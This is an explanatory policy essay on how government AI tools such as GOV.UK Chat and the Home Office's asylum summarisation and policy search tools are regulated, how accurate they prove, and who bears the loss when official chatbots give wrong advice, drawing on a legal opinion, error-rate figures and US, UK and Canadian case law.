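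Britain has no general AI law. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat names the model and describes the pages the tool searches. The requirement is government policy rather than law, so a citizen can't claim compensation merely because a record is missing. The government's *AI Playbook* of February 2025 adds ten principles for departments, including meaningful human control and openness. General laws on equality, human rights, data protection and fair decision-making also apply.

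### The asylum tools under these rules

Only the British rules bind the Home Office, but the others are useful for comparison. Under OMB's definition, the interview summaries would be high-impact if they became a principal basis for decisions, which the Home Office denies. The EU's list covers help with examining asylum applications, so a supplier there would have to rely on the exemption for preparatory work. In Britain, neither tool had a published transparency record when Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* appeared on 12 October 2026. Alsherif and Deen's briefing reports that the Home Office has confirmed it did not follow the *AI Playbook* and referred to the pilots when explaining why. Although the pilots came before the *Playbook*, the full roll-out of both tools came after it.

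The legal opinion of March 2026 bases its main arguments on general law. They differ in how firm they are.

| Subject | Argument | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to inquire | The Home Office must find out how accurate the tools are, whether they are biased and how they affect decisions | Significant risk of a breach without adequate checks |
| Relevant evidence | A caseworker who relies on a summary may miss facts she has to consider | Significant risk |
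| Errors of fact | A decision based on a false summary may be invalid | Significant risk |
| Fairness | Applicants have a right to know that AI is involved and to see its output | Not telling them is likely to be unlawful |
| Data protection | People must be able to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data | A breach if they cannot |
| Equality | The Home Office has published no equality assessment | The lawyers cannot confirm that it has met its duty |

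The opinion adds that many applicants are fleeing torture, so human rights law requires a rigorous examination of their claims. The opinion is advice commissioned by a campaign group, not a court judgment, and it relies on public information.

Norris said in April that the Home Office does not allow caseworkers to use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and requires them to read all the evidence. That requirement answers one criticism in the opinion, which reported finding no clear instruction to read everything. The opinion also assumed that the policy search tool gave no references to its sources, but the Home Office's pilot evaluation describes such references.

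If caseworkers follow the instruction, the arguments about missed evidence and errors of fact become much weaker. The opinion also calls for technical measures and audits to confirm this, but Norris described only general quality checks. The fairness argument does not depend on the instruction in the same way. A summary can show a caseworker a statement the applicant never made, whereas her private notes come from her own reading of the transcript. This difference weakens a reply the Home Office could make, that applicants have no right to see such notes.

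Figures from after the roll-out make the duty to inquire more pressing. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools and* reports that Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed a first assessment. At a second stage, 30 of 56 failed, or 15% of the whole sample. The 22% and 15% rates are both higher than the 9% in the pilot, but the definition of a failure is unclear, so the two periods may not be comparable.

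Open Rights Group objects that the experts checked only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. The number of summaries checked matters far more than the percentage when estimating an error rate. If the experts chose the 203 summaries at random, the true rate of first-stage failures is probably between 16% and 28%, and checking ten times as many would mainly narrow that range. The small percentage is a stronger objection when the concern is protection against errors, because the other 99.7% of cases had no such check. If every case had a summary, even a 15% failure rate would mean 10,500 faulty summaries. Open Rights Group goes too far in saying that the summaries have no quality assurance, since its own figures come from these checks.

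Norris described expert testing of the policy search tool in April, but his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August that the testing had since stopped. The Home Office plans no independent audit. It has promised to publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The article also reports that the independent borders inspector has asked Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspections. The inspector would not confirm which subjects are under consideration.

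### Who bears the loss

An asylum applicant can usually appeal against a refusal, but someone who relies on a chatbot often has no decision to appeal against. If the heating grant chatbot tells the 72-year-old woman that she doesn't qualify, she may never apply, so there is no refusal for her to appeal against. If it tells her neighbor that he qualifies when he doesn't, the agency may later ask for the money back.

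American law mostly leaves the loss from wrong official advice with the citizen who relied on it. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government agency's local representatives told farmers that it would insure their replanted wheat, but a published regulation excluded that wheat. When drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to pay. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a former Navy welder on a disability pension asked how much he could earn. Staff gave him a limit that Congress had already changed, and he lost six months of payments by earning too much. The court ruled against him because only Congress can authorise payments from the Treasury. A chatbot that retrieves an outdated limit could cause the same loss.

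The court also looked beyond the text of the Constitution, reasoning that if wrong advice could bind the government, officials could in effect change the law by mistake, and agencies might give less advice to avoid the cost. The second concern applies to chatbots too, since an agency that had to pay for every wrong answer might block questions about eligibility, which are the ones people most need to ask.

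Tax law requires the IRS to cancel a penalty that results from wrong written advice by one of its officers or employees, if the taxpayer made a specific written request, supplied accurate information and reasonably relied on the reply. The taxpayer still owes the tax. It is doubtful that a chatbot's answer counts as advice from an "officer or employee", and a user who leaves out a source of income would probably fail the condition about accurate information anyway.

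British courts sometimes hold a public body to what it has told someone. The statement must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications, and the person must have disclosed all the important facts. A warning that answers may be wrong, like the one in GOV.UK Chat, could count as a qualification. Courts are also reluctant to make a public body pay a benefit that the law does not allow.

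Private companies have less protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a man that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's own website said otherwise. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded him damages for negligent misrepresentation, finding that he had no reason to doubt one part of the website more than another. The decision concerned a small claim against a business and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning about the website would apply equally well to a government portal.

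The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied this problem before governments adopted language models. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), they examined the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks set questions and then gives an answer. They use the word "simplexity" for guidance that presents complicated law as if it were simple, without changing the law or pointing out what the guidance omits. They found that such answers can depart from the law, either for or against the taxpayer, and that taxpayers who rely on them have little protection. People who depend on the free tool carry more of the risk than those who can afford a tax adviser, who get an opinion on their own circumstances that may also help them avoid penalties.

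The tools that Blank and Osofsky studied followed fixed paths, so two people who entered the same facts got the same simplified answer. A language model can invent a rule or leave out something different each time, and its fluent replies to personal details may look more like individual advice.

Disclaimers can encourage people to check an answer, but they also shift the loss to those least able to check it and weaken the agency's reason to improve its tool. Suppose 20,000 people ask about a $400 grant, and the chatbot wrongly tells 1% of them that they don't qualify. If none of those 200 people claims the grant, they lose $80,000 in total. The agency spends that much less on grants, and it would have to pay to fix the chatbot's search.

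An agency could accept a late claim from anyone who met the conditions at the time and can show that the tool gave a wrong answer. It would pay these people only what they would have received by claiming on time, though legislators might have to allow an exception to the deadline. The agency could also waive penalties for people who relied on an answer in good faith. Both remedies require proof of what the tool wrote, so the agency would need to keep its logs for at least as long as people can claim, and let users save a dated copy of the conversation.
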